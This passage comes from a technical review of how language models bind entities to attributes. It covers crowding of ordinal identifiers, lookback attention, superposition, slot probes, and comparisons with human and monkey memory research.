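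The last fact has only a small advantage in Zhou's experiments, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position worked well at both ends of a list of twenty. The methods may explain some of the difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied a whole activation, which can include information that a fact was last. Zhou's ordinal vectors contain only the average difference between two places, and Zhou also found that whole states work better.

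A fact's address also seems to depend a little on whether the fact comes last. When Zhou shortened the lists, the address of the last remaining fact differed slightly from its address in the full list. In Llama, it was farther from its neighbor by 0.075 times the first gap. This extra distance helps the last fact, but much less than the wide first gap helps the first.

### The comparison with human memory

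Zhou compares these results with serial recall, in which people repeat a list in order and remember the beginning especially well. Zhou sees a parallel in how the first address is easily reached while the later ones are crowded. Readers also most easily retrieve the person mentioned first in a sentence.

The curves have similar shapes, but the underlying codes seem to differ. In *Positional Information in Short-term Memory* (Henson, 1999), 24 students memorized lists of seven words, with a pause that split each list into a group of three and a group of four. If people count only from the start of a group, they should tend to misplace the last word of the group of three in third place in the group of four. If they also keep track of the end, they should tend to misplace it in last place. The second error was more common, at 19 percent of the relevant errors compared with 12 percent for the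 first.

Henson concludes that people code a word's position relative to both the start and the end of its group, so the third place in a group of three has a different code from the third place in a group of four. But the third fact has nearly the same address no matter how many facts follow it.

The test also differs. In serial recall, people normally begin with the first word, and *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall* includes this in its account of memory, as do several earlier models. People may recall the first word better because it comes out before any other word can interfere. A language model asked only about the fifth fact does not have to go through the first four.

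People's recall errors fit the crowding prediction better than language models' errors do. Henson found that most words people misplaced came from adjacent positions in the same group, whereas Ravulapalli and Chadha found that language models' mistakes in ordinary recall were no more likely to involve neighbors. But the human pattern has another possible explanation. *The Working Memory Model and the relationship between immediate serial recall* assumed that people remember a run of words from the start of a list and another from the end, and place any other words at random in between. This assumption produced a distribution of errors close to the real one without any position codes for the words in the middle.

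## How attention compares identifiers in a few dimensions

Zhou's noise model assumes that a language model picks the nearest fact address but doesn't specify which operation picks it. Feng and Steinhardt suggested that the operation is attention, which would give similar scores to identifiers that lie close together.

### The lookback mechanism

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced such a comparison through the layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The model has to bind each drink, the attribute, to both a person and a container.

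In a recurring pattern called a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the address, sits alongside information that the model may use later, called the payload. The copy at the later token, where the model uses the payload, is called the pointer. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Their dot product is high because both come from the same source, so the head copies the payload to the later token.

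The model answers the question about Carla's cup with two lookbacks:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Carla" and "cup" contain ordering IDs, which mark them as the second person and the second container.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the activation at "coffee" contains copies of both IDs, which serve as the address. It also contains coffee's own ordering ID as the second drink, which is the payload.
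3. The model copies the IDs of "Carla" and "cup" to the question and, by about layer 34, to the last token, where they serve as the pointer.
4. Attention matches the pointer with the address, and the last token receives the ordering ID of "coffee" but not yet the word.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this ID as a new pointer, finds "coffee" in the story and retrieves the word.

The best evidence for the last two steps comes from copying the last token's activation from another story into this one. The other story has the people and containers in the opposite order and different drinks, and its correct answer is "tea", the first drink it mentions. When Prakash and colleagues copied the activation in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story and the wrong answer in both stories. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered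 "tea" in all 80 cases. The activation therefore encodes the answer's position in the list before it encodes the word itself.

Another experiment shows that the answer depends on whether the pointer matches the address, not on which ID an entity has. Prakash and colleagues swapped the ordering IDs of the two people and of the two containers. When they let the rest of the run adjust, the answer stayed the same because the pointer and the address changed together. When they held the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model named the other drink.

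Feng and colleagues describe a similar two-step process in Tulu-2-13b. The model retrieves Bob's binding ID around layer 15, then uses it to look up Bob's country around layer 30.

A binding error could arise in either lookback. If the first retrieves the ordering ID of the wrong drink, the second will return the wrong word even if it works correctly. Prakash and colleagues did not study such errors, since they analyzed only stories that the model answered correctly. Their stories also have just two people, so the identifiers need not be close together in activation space.

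### Splitting a head's score into order and word

An attention score could be high because the order matches, the word matches, or both. Lee and colleagues developed a method called contrastive covariance to separate these contributions.

They start with a query and two keys. One key matches the query in the feature of interest, such as order, and the other doesn't, while the keys do not differ systematically in anything else. For many such triples, they compute q kᵀ, a table in which each entry multiplies one coordinate of the query by one coordinate of the key. They then average the tables and subtract:

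C⁺ = average of q kᵀ over keys that match

C⁻ = average of q kᵀ over keys that do not match

ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻

Any feature that behaves the same way in both conditions cancels out. Suppose queries and keys had only two coordinates, one for order and one for the word, each equal to 1 or −1. The product of the query's and key's order coordinates is always 1 when the order matches and always −1 when it doesn't. The other three products have the same average in both conditions. Subtracting the averages gives a ΔC of 2 in the entry for order and 0 everywhere else.

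In a real head, a feature may spread over many coordinates. Lee and colleagues therefore apply singular value decomposition, which breaks ΔC into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, and gives each pair a strength. They define the feature's rank as the number of pairs needed to account for 99 percent of the sum of squared strengths. In small heads they trained on artificial data, the method recovered the true ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the features.

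### Nine objects in nine boxes

To study language models, Lee and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts that each place nine objects in nine boxes ("the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z") and ask which box one object is in. The object is the entity and the box is the attribute. They kept the nine attention heads that attended to the correct box at least 30 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. They took the queries from the last token and the keys from the box labels.

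To isolate the effect of order, they compared the box at the queried object's place in the list with the boxes at other places. They shuffled the objects between prompts but always asked about the same one, so the word could not explain the difference. To isolate the effect of the word, they copied each prompt and replaced the queried object in both the list and the question, for example "jam" with "pen". They kept the box in the same place to rule out an effect of order.

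Lee and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, order usually took up 2 or 3 dimensions of a head's queries and keys, and word identity took up 9 or 10, though the numbers varied between heads. They stopped growing once there were enough entities, so the model does not seem to use more dimensions for order when the list is longer.

Order uses only two or three of the 128 dimensions in each of this model's heads, or about 2 percent. The size of the head alone therefore doesn't explain any crowding, although other features may occupy the remaining dimensions. Nine identifiers need eight dimensions to all be equally far apart, so in two or three dimensions some pairs must be closer together than others.

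The larger subspace for word identity fits the finding in *Mixing Mechanisms* that words can help models identify an entity when its position is represented imprecisely. But similar words may still be close together in that subspace. Lee and colleagues found that the keys for countries, states and cities formed a cluster in another type of head, which picks out the items of one category from a list. If binding heads arrange words in a similar way, this could help explain why models confused keys that shared most of their words.

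The 99 percent threshold may also leave out weak directions that the model uses, for example to separate the middle places of a list. A direction that accounts for just under 1 percent of the sum of squares can still have a strength of almost a tenth of the total.

### Moving attention to the wrong box

To test whether the heads use these subspaces, Lee and colleagues took the key k of the correct box and the key k′ of another box chosen at random, and exchanged only the parts inside a subspace:

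new k = k + P(k′ − k)

new k′ = k′ + P(k − k′)

P is the projection onto the subspace. In 1,000 test prompts about objects not used to find the order subspace, exchanging either the order part or the word part alone moved some of the attention to the other box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging the parts in random subspaces of the same rank had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Qwen3-4B but report the ranks only for Llama.

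These results show where a head attends, not what the model answers. A model may have several heads that locate the box, so changing where one of them attends may not change the answer.

Lee and colleagues also split the query into an order part, a word part and a remainder. Because the score is linear in the query, it splits in the same way:

score = order score + word score + unexplained score

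In one example, the order part of the score wrongly favored box B, while the word part wrongly gave weight to box A. The head seemed to rely more on words than on order, though this may be because the word subspace has more dimensions. A sizable share of the score remained unexplained.

Such mistakes may not show up in the attention weights. If the correct box has a total score of 7 and a wrong box has 3, the correct one gets 98 percent of the attention the two share. If something lowers the correct score to 4, its share falls to 73 percent. An edit can weaken the correct score enough for an existing wrong score to matter, which may be one reason edited models make so many more mistakes than unedited ones.

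### Why few dimensions lead to crowding

The calculations in this part illustrate how much room a few dimensions provide if identifiers have to stay within a distance R of a central point. They are not measurements of any model.

If n points are evenly spaced from end to end on a line of length 2R, neighbors are 2R/(n − 1) apart, which is 0.25R for 9 points and 0.105R for 20. If they are evenly spaced around a circle of radius R, neighbors are 2R sin(π/n) apart, which is 0.68R for 9 points and 0.31R for 20.

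To see what this does to attention, suppose that all queries and keys have the same direction-independent length. The score is then β times the dot product of two unit vectors, where β measures how sharply the head responds to a match. Two unit vectors at distance d have a dot product of 1 − d²/2. A query that points exactly at the right key therefore scores β there and β(1 − d²/2) at a neighbor, and the head favors the right key by a factor of

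exp(βd²/2)

With β = 10, the factor is about 148 at a distance of 1 but only 3.5 at a distance of 0.5. Halving the distance cuts the margin to a quarter, as in the formula for the grid experiment, and the factor shrinks much more because it depends exponentially on the margin.

The table combines the two calculations for R = 1 and β = 10. The values for the sphere use the best known arrangements of 9 and 20 points.

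| Arrangement | Dimensions | Smallest gap, 9 points | Smallest gap, 20 points | Factor over nearest neighbor, 9 points | Factor over nearest neighbor, 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 0.25 | 0.105 | – | – |
| Circle | 2 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Sphere | 3 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 790 | 25 |
| All equally far apart | 8 or 19 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 77,000 | 37,000 |

On the circle, the right item gets 84 percent of the attention when there are 9 items and 39 percent when there are 20, and most of the rest goes to its two neighbors. With 20 items, β would have to rise from 10 to 48 for the right item to again get 10 times as much attention as each neighbor. If there were enough dimensions to keep all 20 items equally far apart, the right one would still get more than 99.9 percent of the attention with β at 10. In this example, adding items causes crowding mainly because the number of dimensions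 stays the same. Lee and colleagues found the same for order.

If the keys lie on a straight line, their dot products with a query rise steadily from one end to the other, so the highest score is always at an end. An attention head that read order from a single direction could therefore find only the first or last item. This might contribute to the advantage of the first and last entities in lists of twenty, though none of these experiments tests the idea.

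Two dimensions are enough to find any item. Suppose that the key of item k is (k, −k²/2) and the query for item p is (p, 1). Their dot product is

pk − k²/2 = p²/2 − (k − p)²/2

This score is highest when k = p and falls with the squared distance from p. So a head can pick the nearest address, as Zhou's model assumes, even though it computes only dot products. However, the key of item 20 is about 200 units long. If the model has to keep its keys short, it must shrink the whole curve, which also shrinks the gaps between keys.

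Unlike the identifiers in these examples, real ones need not be evenly spaced, as Zhou's measurements show. A head can also stretch the directions it uses to compare identifiers, which has the same effect as a larger β. Several heads can also work together, each using its own two or three dimensions.

### Measuring similarity by what the model responds to

The method that Feng and colleagues used to find their 50-dimensional binding subspace also gives each direction a weight, which straight-line distance does not.

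With the two people's identifiers at their midpoint, and the two countries' at theirs, they consider a small shift x in the people's identifiers and a small shift y in the countries', and define F(x, y) as the average probability of the correct country. Neither shift helps much on its own, so to a good approximation,

F(x, y) = F(0, 0) + xᵀHy

The matrix H contains second derivatives of F and is part of its Hessian. Each entry measures how much a shift in one direction for people helps when combined with a shift in one direction for countries. H therefore estimates the comparison that the model carries out, without singling out any attention head.

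Singular value decomposition splits H into U S Vᵀ, where the columns of U are directions for people, those of V are directions for countries, and S contains their strengths. Feng and colleagues then measure the similarity of two activations Z_s and Z_t in layer 15 as

Z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z_t

using only the 50 strongest directions. If one direction has four times the strength of another, a difference along it counts four times as much toward distance.

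The weights and the choice of directions both affect how well the comparison works. Feng and colleagues built propositional probes, which read facts such as "Carol lives in Italy" from the activations. Linear probes first detect which names, countries, foods and occupations the text mentions, and the method then assigns each country, food and occupation to the name with the most similar activation. For texts with two people and six facts, it got all six right 97 percent of the time. It almost never did so when they replaced the similarity measure with an ordinary dot product in a different 50-dimensional subspace, trained to swap two entities. A subspace that works for swapping identifiers can therefore be poor for measuring distances between them.

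The probes did worse on more natural texts. They got all six facts right in 55 percent of short stories and 26 percent of Spanish translations, compared with 93 and 40 percent when Feng and colleagues asked the model directly. Some of these failures came from the probes that detect words, especially food words, and not from the similarity measure.

The probes are more useful when something makes the model answer wrongly. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model gave all six facts correctly for only 7 percent of the simple texts, but the probes still recovered all six from 98 percent. Crowding can't explain these wrong answers, because the identifiers were far enough apart for the probes to match every fact with the right person.

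In the texts about nurses and CEOs, stereotypes also affected the probes, though less than they affected the model's answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that gender bias influences both how the model binds and how it answers. Dai and colleagues' regression method was more accurate on these texts than the similarity measure Feng and colleagues used, so some of the apparent bias in binding may come from that measure.

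The 50 dimensions that Feng and colleagues found and the 2 or 3 that Lee and colleagues found for order measure different things. Lee and colleagues counted the dimensions that one head uses for one feature. Feng and colleagues looked for directions that affect the answer through any head in any layer, and nine heads with three different dimensions each could use 27. Feng and colleagues also suspect that some of the 50 directions have nothing to do with binding. The model as a whole therefore probably uses fewer than 50 dimensions for order, but it could use more than 3.

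### Bending a curve to keep values apart

A model can make better use of a few dimensions by arranging values along a curve that bends through all of those dimensions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found such a curve in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when they studied how it places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line.

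Researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among the 150 averages, which lay along a twisting curve. Replacing only the part of the activation in these six dimensions with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

The counts lie on a curve, even though a linear probe predicted them with an R² of 0.985. The identifiers in the seven-box experiment could also lie on a curve, with order increasing steadily along the order direction while the identifiers bend through other directions. They would then be farther apart than their positions along the order direction suggest.

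Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions. First, 150 counts on a line must either be so close together that they are hard to tell apart, or extend so far that the largest have very long vectors, which cause problems for a transformer. Second, a model can rotate a curve to line it up with another one, whereas in a single dimension it can only stretch and shift.

Bending the circle into two further dimensions can more than double the smallest gap between points. Suppose the 20 points on a circle from the table also go around a second circle, in the added dimensions, three times while they go around the first once. After rescaling to keep every vector at length one, the smallest gap rises from 0.31 to 0.68, as wide as for 9 points on a single circle. With β = 10, the right item's share of the attention rises from 39 to 83 percent.

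The bending also makes similarity rise again at longer distances. In this example, an item's similarity to the others falls from 0.77 for its neighbor to −0.25 four places away, then rises to 0.25 six places away. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern, which they call ringing, among the counts. They describe it as interference from packing many vectors into a few dimensions. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its nearest neighbors and repelling all others, and the points settled into a rippled curve with the same pattern. If entity identifiers lay on such a curve, then in some binding errors the model could choose an entity several places away instead of a neighbor.

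Attention heads can compare two quantities even when their activations look dissimilar. In this task, the model compares the current count with the width of earlier lines. The directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the head's weight matrices act on them. Inside the head, they align almost perfectly, with a small offset that makes the head respond when the line is nearly full.

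No single head separates all the values well. For example, one head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads have different offsets and vary most in different ranges, and the sum of all the heads' outputs is evenly spaced. Several binding heads could in principle divide up a list of entities in the same way, with each head separating positions that another head doesn't separate well.

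Small errors matter less in counting characters than in binding entities to attributes. Gurnee and colleagues' probes for the character count were typically off by about five, which matters only near the end of a line, whereas an error of one place in a list of entities gives the wrong person's attribute. The model's features for the count also cover wider ranges as the count grows, so it distinguishes large counts less precisely than small ones. Zhou's fact addresses similarly get closer together later in the list, even though they can use more than one dimension.

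## Superposition and the crowding of identifiers compared

Twenty identifiers have little room in two or three dimensions, yet a language model's activations can represent far more features than they have dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that the model represents, such as that a text is in French or mentions a dog. The model fits in the extra features by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. Superposition and crowding both limit how many things a model can keep apart, but they predict different errors.

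### Nearly perpendicular directions

If each feature has its own direction w, the activation h is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength x:

h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n

A later layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with w_i. If all the directions have length one, the result is

w_i·h = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j (w_i·w_j)

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference from the other features. The interference is zero if all the directions are perpendicular to each other, but a d-dimensional space has at most d such directions.

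In a space with d dimensions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions is much larger than d and grows exponentially with it. Two random unit vectors typically have an overlap, or dot product, of about 1/√d, which is 0.014 in 5,120 dimensions, 0.09 in 128 and 0.58 in three. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when there are many more directions than dimensions, no arrangement can bring the largest overlap below about 1/√d.

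Random overlaps are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel. If k features of strength one are active at once, the interference has a standard deviation of √((k − 1)/d). In 5,120 dimensions, this is 0.04 for ten other active features and 0.14 for a hundred, compared with a signal of 1. Features that the model could represent but are absent from the text add no interference.

The number of features active at once is a tighter limit than the number of possible features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, even if the next layer has to read them linearly. But according to Shi and colleagues, a single linear read-out that works for every combination of k active features needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as k². A decoder that searches for a small set of features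 to explain the vector can work with a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k.

### Why sparse features can share dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows how superposition arises in small networks. Each network compresses a list of features into a shorter vector and is trained to reconstruct the list from it. The last step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes some of the interference between features.

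One network had to fit five features of different importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

A pair of opposite directions shows why sparsity (features being rarely active) matters. Suppose two features share one dimension, one pointing right and the other left. If only one is active, the sign identifies it, and ReLU sets the other's spurious negative value to zero. If both are active at equal strength, they cancel and neither can be recovered. But if each is active 10 percent of the time, independently of the other, both are active only 1 percent of the time. Dropping one feature would lose it every time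 it was active.

Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, work the same way. The network can read any one feature exactly, but all three together add up to zero, the same as when no features are active.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Researchers have since tested one prediction, about model width, in language models.

### Interference and model width

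If typical overlaps are about 1/√d, squared overlaps should fall as 1/d. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a toy model's error also falls as 1/d when the model represents all its features in superposition. They also examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the matrix that turns the final activation into scores for each token, the mean squared overlap between tokens' vectors fell roughly as 1/d. The part of the models' prediction error that depends on size fell as 1/d^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent.

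This is close to the predicted power of 1, but other parts of a model also improve with size. Shi and colleagues think the mechanism behind the connection has yet to be established.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied toy models with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. They found that networks whose vectors were too narrow represented some features well and ignored the rest, even though all were equally common. Above a critical width, the networks represented every feature. This width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once.

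Above the critical width, doubling the width halves the error, and doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples it. Guo and colleagues attribute the error to interference. The variance of this interference is the product of the number of active features, their mean squared strength, and the mean squared overlap.

### How many items fit in one vector

Gallant and Okaywe (2013), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, calculated how many items one can add together and still recognize. Each item is a random vector with D components, each either +1 or −1. They add S of these and take the dot product of the sum with every item, including N that are not in the sum.

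An item in the sum scores D plus noise with variance (S − 1)D. An item outside it scores zero plus noise with variance SD. The difference between the two scores therefore has a mean of D and a standard deviation of √((2S − 1)D), and the outside item scores higher with probability

Φ̄(√(D/(2S − 1)))

Here Φ̄ is the tail probability from Zhou's noise model. There are N × S such pairs, so the probability of no mistakes at all is approximately

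1 − N S Φ̄(√(D/(2S − 1)))

For S = 20, N = 1,000 and D = 899, the square root is 4.8 and Φ̄(4.8) is about 1 in 1.26 million. Multiplying by 20,000 pairs gives an error rate of 1.6 percent, so the separation is perfect 98.4 percent of the time.

| Items in the sum | Items to reject | Dimensions for at least 98% error-free separation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 899 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 6,927 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 90,000 |

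Simulations of the two smaller cases gave almost the same figures. But perfect separation is a strict standard. In the smallest case, 350 dimensions were enough for 18 of the 20 highest-scoring items to be in the sum.

The formula also shows that the required dimensions depend more on the number of items in the sum than on the number of items to reject. Doubling the items to reject from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the required dimensions from 899 to about 950, while doubling the items in the sum from 20 to 40 raises them to about 1,925.

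These figures assume independent random vectors of equal length, added with equal weight. The vectors in a trained language model are not independent, and Gallant and Okaywe note that giving similar items similar vectors makes them harder to tell apart. A plain sum also records only which items are present. The sum is the same for "the smart girl saw the gray elephant" and "the smart elephant saw the gray girl". Gallant and Okaywe therefore multiply each phrase's vector by a random matrix that marks the phrase's role.

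### Superposition inside an attention head

Superposition can also occur in the queries and keys that attention compares. Lee and colleagues showed this by training single attention heads on an artificial task. Each of 16 items has a label and two hidden variables, which correspond roughly to order and word identity in a list of entities. The query contains the hidden variables of one item, and the head has to find that item and return its label.

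The first variable has r_1 independent coordinates and the second has r_2. When the head had at least r_1 + r_2 dimensions, it kept the coordinates separate, so each coordinate of the query mainly affected the score through the same coordinate of the key. When it had fewer, it stored the variables in overlapping directions, so a coordinate of one variable in the query also interacted with coordinates of the other variable in the key. In a list of entities, this would be like scoring an item higher for its word because the question asks for a certain place.

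Overlap did not necessarily cause many errors. The heads had 8 or 16 dimensions and were 99 percent accurate in all but one setting, including settings with more coordinates than dimensions. The exception was 8-dimensional heads with continuous variables, which were about 85 percent accurate. Lee and colleagues suggest that attention tolerates the overlap because the item with the highest score takes most of the attention, so small errors in the other scores make little difference.

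They leave open how often this happens in real models. In the Llama-3.1-8B heads they studied, order and word identity together usually took up 11 to 13 of 128 dimensions, so these two features alone would not force an overlap.

### A binding-error formula from neuroscience

Brains have a similar binding problem. In *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2022), monkeys chose between two offers of juice, one on the left of a screen and one on the right. To choose well, a monkey has to bind each offer's value to its position. The researchers analyzed 929 neurons in five brain regions.

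Suppose the neurons' response to an offer is the sum of a part for its value and a part for its position, and the responses to the two offers add up. A high offer on the left and a low one on the right then produce

value(high) + position(left) + value(low) + position(right)

Swapping the values gives the same four terms, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases, however far apart the vectors for "high" and "low" are. Feng and Steinhardt's additive formula would have the same problem if a language model added the activations of France and Thailand into one vector. The sum would contain both countries and both binding IDs, but not which ID belonged to which country. The formula works because the countries are on separate tokens.

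To avoid the ambiguity, the neurons need an additional response that is specific to each combination of value and position. Let Δ be the distance that this response creates between the correct combination and a swapped one, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Johnston and colleagues derive

binding error rate ≈ N_S Φ̄(Δ/2σ)

N_S is the average number of alternatives that would look identical without the additional response. With one alternative, the formula gives the same error rate as Zhou's model does for two addresses. At a distance of 4σ, the rate is about 11 percent with five alternatives, compared with 2.3 percent with one, because the formula adds up the errors from all the alternatives, as the lower limit on success in Zhou's model does.

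The monkeys' choices provide some support. In sessions where the neural subspaces for left and right values overlapped more, the monkeys more often chose the worse offer. The correlations were weak, between 0.15 and 0.21, and appeared only in the delay after an offer left the screen. The experiment also could not observe binding errors directly, and a monkey can choose badly for other reasons.

### Where the two limits differ

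Superposition and crowding both depend on overlap, noise and the number of competitors. In Gallant and Okaywe's formula, the signal is D and the noise comes from the other items in the sum. In the formulas of Zhou and of Johnston and colleagues, the signal is the distance between two alternatives, and the noise can come from any source. All three formulas apply the same function, Φ̄, to the signal-to-noise ratio, and in all three, errors increase with the number of alternatives.

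The main difference is where the competing items are.

| | Superposition | Crowding of identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the items | Added together in one vector | Mostly on separate tokens |
| Source of confusion | Interference from other active features | Small gaps between identifiers, relative to noise |
| Arrangement | Directions spread over many dimensions | An ordered curve in a few dimensions |
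| Effect of adding an item | More noise for every item | A new neighbor for some items |
| Likely wrong answers | Any other item, if directions are random | Neighbors in the list |
| What should help | A wider vector | More dimensions for identifiers, or wider spacing |

Most identifiers are in separate activation vectors rather than added together in one. "Alice" and "Bob" each have their own activation, and their identifiers interfere with each other only when attention compares them with a query. The number of features active at each name can stay the same even if the text mentions twenty people.

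Adding items should therefore have different effects in the two cases. If a model added all the facts in a list into one vector, going from four facts to eight would raise the interference for every fact equally, by about 53 percent, because √7 is 1.53 times √3. If the facts have separate addresses on a curve, new facts should mainly affect those nearby. Zhou's edits fit the second case better. In Qwen, the first fact remained easy to reach in longer lists, while the average success rate fell by more than half between four facts and eight.

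The two limits aren't completely separate, because attention adds together the value vectors it retrieves. If a head gives Thailand 62 percent of its attention and France 38 percent, the token after the question receives a mixture of both countries' value vectors. Crowded identifiers may have caused the mixture, but both countries are now represented in the same vector. If their value vectors are nearly perpendicular, later layers can still determine which contribution is larger.

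### Neighbors or any other item

Both limits predict that accuracy falls as a list grows, so a decline alone is not enough to distinguish them. Wang and Sun tested models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters and interpreted the steady decline they found as a sign of limited working memory. The wrong answers are better evidence of which kind of limit causes the decline.

In the earlier example of seven addresses on a line, about 99 percent of the errors for an item in the middle are confusions with its two neighbors. If the items instead have random directions in a large space, all six wrong answers are about equally likely, so the same two items should account for only about a third of the errors.

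The evidence is mixed. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, the unexplained answers after an edit clustered around the indicated place, as crowding predicts. But in ordinary recall, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no more errors on neighbors than expected by chance. This is closer to the prediction of superposition with random directions, although a model that has lost the information in the list and is guessing would produce the same pattern.

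Errors on neighbors are not proof of crowding either, since the models in Gong's N-back experiments confused adjacent positions that a probe could separate.

Superposition can also favor particular wrong answers, because trained models do not use random directions. If "coach" and "editor" have similar vectors, interference should make a model confuse them wherever they are in the list. A better test would place similar words far apart and dissimilar words next to each other. Confusion between similar words would then suggest that their vectors overlap, while confusion between neighboring words would suggest that their identifiers are crowded.

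### Width or rank

Superposition predicts that wider models can hold more items. In Gallant and Okaywe's formula, the number of items in the sum grows almost in proportion to the number of dimensions. Crowding depends instead on the rank of the binding subspace, which does not necessarily grow with the model.

Measured binding capacity grows faster than model width. Liu and colleagues infer from DeepMind's Chinchilla models that parameter count grows as width to the power 2.52, so doubling the parameters widens a model by about 32 percent. If capacity were proportional to width, it would also grow by about 32 percent, but it grew by 77 percent with each doubling in the models of up to 3 billion parameters that Ravulapalli and Chadha measured. Their confidence interval for the exponent relating capacity to parameter count is 0.67 to 1.25, well above the 0.40 that width alone would give.

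Within some model families, size had little effect or an irregular one. The halfway threshold for recall was between 3 and 6 pairs in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, even though the larger models are also wider. In Qwen2.5, it rose from 3 to 10 to at least 24 pairs as the models grew from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, then fell to 16 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Training seems to matter at least as much as width. A transformer with only 5 million parameters, trained directly on the task, could handle about 3.7 pairs, while the trend for pretrained models predicts 0.14. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against treating this as a 26-fold gain, because the two capacities are measured differently and the trend isn't meaningful below one pair. Still, a very small model can learn to bind several pairs, so lack of width is unlikely to explain why much larger models fail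 at three to six.

None of this shows that rank is the limit instead. Showing that would require measuring the rank of the binding subspace in models of different widths and comparing it with their errors.

Greater width could also reduce crowding errors without changing the rank, because interference from unrelated features adds noise to the identifiers. Suppose two identifiers are 0.5 apart, and the activation also contains 100 unrelated features of strength one in random directions. In 5,120 dimensions, the noise along the line between the identifiers has a standard deviation of 0.14, and Zhou's formula gives an error rate of 3.7 percent. Doubling the width lowers the error rate to 0.6 percent if the spacing and the number of active features stay the same. Moving the identifiers 41 percent farther apart at the original width has the same effect.

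## Two entities recorded on a single token

Superposition concerns items added together in one vector, whereas most identifiers lie on separate tokens. In *Slot Machines* (April 2026), Bogdan and Lindsey studied an intermediate case, in which the activation at one token contains the attributes of two entities. The model represented the two attributes well apart but didn't use one of them when it answered direct questions. Some binding errors may therefore occur because a model doesn't use information it has, even when that information is well separated.

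### Reading several characters from one activation

Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as calm, brave or honest. They ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B and recorded the activation in layer 45 of 64 at the period ending each sentence.

An ordinary linear probe learns one direction for each trait. It would miss a trait that has one direction while the text is describing its owner and another direction later on. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore trained four sets of trait classifiers, which they call slots, and a router for each character that decides how much each slot counts. For an activation h, the 15 trait scores for one character are

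α_1 W_1 h + α_2 W_2 h + α_3 W_3 h + α_4 W_4 h

Each matrix W turns the activation into 15 scores. The weights α add up to one and depend on both the character and the activation. The slots acquired their roles during training, in which the probe predicted, at every period, the trait of every character described so far.

Two slots took on clear roles. The current-entity slot holds the trait of the character the text is describing, and the prior-entity slot holds the trait of the character described just before. If Bob's description follows Alice's, the activations in Bob's description contain his trait in the current-entity slot and hers in the prior-entity slot.

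The probe decoded the current character's trait almost perfectly and the preceding character's with high accuracy. Accuracy fell for older characters, except for the first, whose trait remained decodable far into the text. The table shows the average accuracy over all characters and periods for probes with different numbers of slots. Chance accuracy is 6.7 percent.

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots | 5 slots |
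|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

These averages look low because most of the predictions concern older characters. Of the 144 predictions for each prompt, 32 are about the current character and 28 about the preceding one. A probe that was perfect on the current character and guessed on the rest would score 27 percent, and one that was also perfect on the preceding character would score 46 percent. These figures are close to the measured accuracy with one and two slots, respectively.

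Bogdan and Lindsey also trained a separate classifier for every combination of character and period. The same pattern appeared, so it doesn't come from the way the slots share their weights.

### How far apart the two records are

The weights of the two slots have a correlation of only 0.11, so the slots read nearly unrelated directions. They also arrange the traits differently. The similarities between pairs of traits in the prior-entity slot have a correlation of 0.34 with those in the current-entity slot. If one slot were a rotated copy of the other, this correlation would be close to 1.

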